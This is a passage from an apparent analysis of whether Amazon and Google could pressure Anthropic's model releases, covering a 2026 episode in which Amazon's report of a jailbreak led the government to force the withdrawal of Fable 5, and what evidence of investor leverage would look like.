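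| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department bars Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone, because it cannot check users' nationality |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

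The last two dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new version blocked more cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older, less capable model. Amazon's discovery therefore contributed to making Fable 5 less available and changing its safeguards. This is the clearest known case of an investor affecting an Anthropic release.

Published accounts differ on how the warning came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call arranged for another purpose, and that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source quoted by Politico who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

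It is not known whether Jassy expected the government to act against Anthropic. He told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the problem first, and there is no report that it asked for anything in return. Amazon influenced what happened, but that is different from using leverage to get something it wanted.

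The government might have acted without Amazon. At least five other unnamed companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared Mythos.

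Some observers wondered whether Amazon had acted for competitive reasons. It sells its own models and owns part of OpenAI, so it could have gained from Fable 5's absence. But it also lost sales on Bedrock and put the value of its stake in Anthropic at risk. Concern for its cloud customers' security is at least as good an explanation.

Jassy's influence came mainly from Amazon's standing with the government, which does not depend on its stake in Anthropic or their contracts. Officials listened to him because he runs one of the world's largest cloud companies. Without any shares in Anthropic, Amazon would have had the same customers to protect, the same access to officials, and slightly less reason to keep quiet. Its researchers could also have tested the model without commercial ties to Anthropic, because the model was on public sale.

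Anthropic responded to Amazon's assessment by arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that users could get the same results from other models. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the government had overreacted. Officials told Axios that they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but an Anthropic source said that the company received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

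On either account, Anthropic disabled the model only after the government issued a legal order, which shows it was willing to disagree with its main cloud provider about safety. But resisting also protected Anthropic's sales, so the episode is poor evidence of what it would do if Amazon wanted a model released sooner.

### What would count as evidence of pressure

The most direct evidence of leverage would be a message in which Amazon or Google linked a release date to chips, money or sales support, but no such message is public. The CMA's 2024 review of internal documents found that Google's contacts with Anthropic were mostly technical, but the review predates nearly all the events described here. The FTC's current safety inquiry could turn up newer correspondence.

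A contract could also create pressure, for example by setting a deadline for new models or a penalty for missing it. In the closest known example, FTC staff found that one partnership barred the release of a model before it was available on the partner's cloud, though that partnership may not have been one of Anthropic's. Such a ban would be more likely to delay releases than speed them up, because a cloud company that was not ready could hold up the launch everywhere. The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus are partly redacted, so it is unclear whether they include terms that create this kind of pressure.

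Investor pressure would be easier to see if Anthropic reversed a decision. If it announced a delay and then released the model early, after an investor had objected and without new evidence that the model was safe, pressure would be a reasonable explanation. Nothing like this has happened in public. Anthropic kept its limits on military use and its data terms, and it withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order. The pause it announced on 30 November was only days old in early December, so it could still test whether investors have this influence.

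If pressure from Amazon or Google changed a decision before Anthropic announced it, the public would see no reversal, but some employees might know. Anthropic's policy requires it to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and forbids agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Anthropic may remove details from the public version of a report to meet its obligations to business partners, but it must disclose that it has removed something. Many people could notice if Amazon pushed Anthropic to override a written safety assessment, but they would be much less likely to learn of a private conversation between Jassy and Amodei about a launch date.
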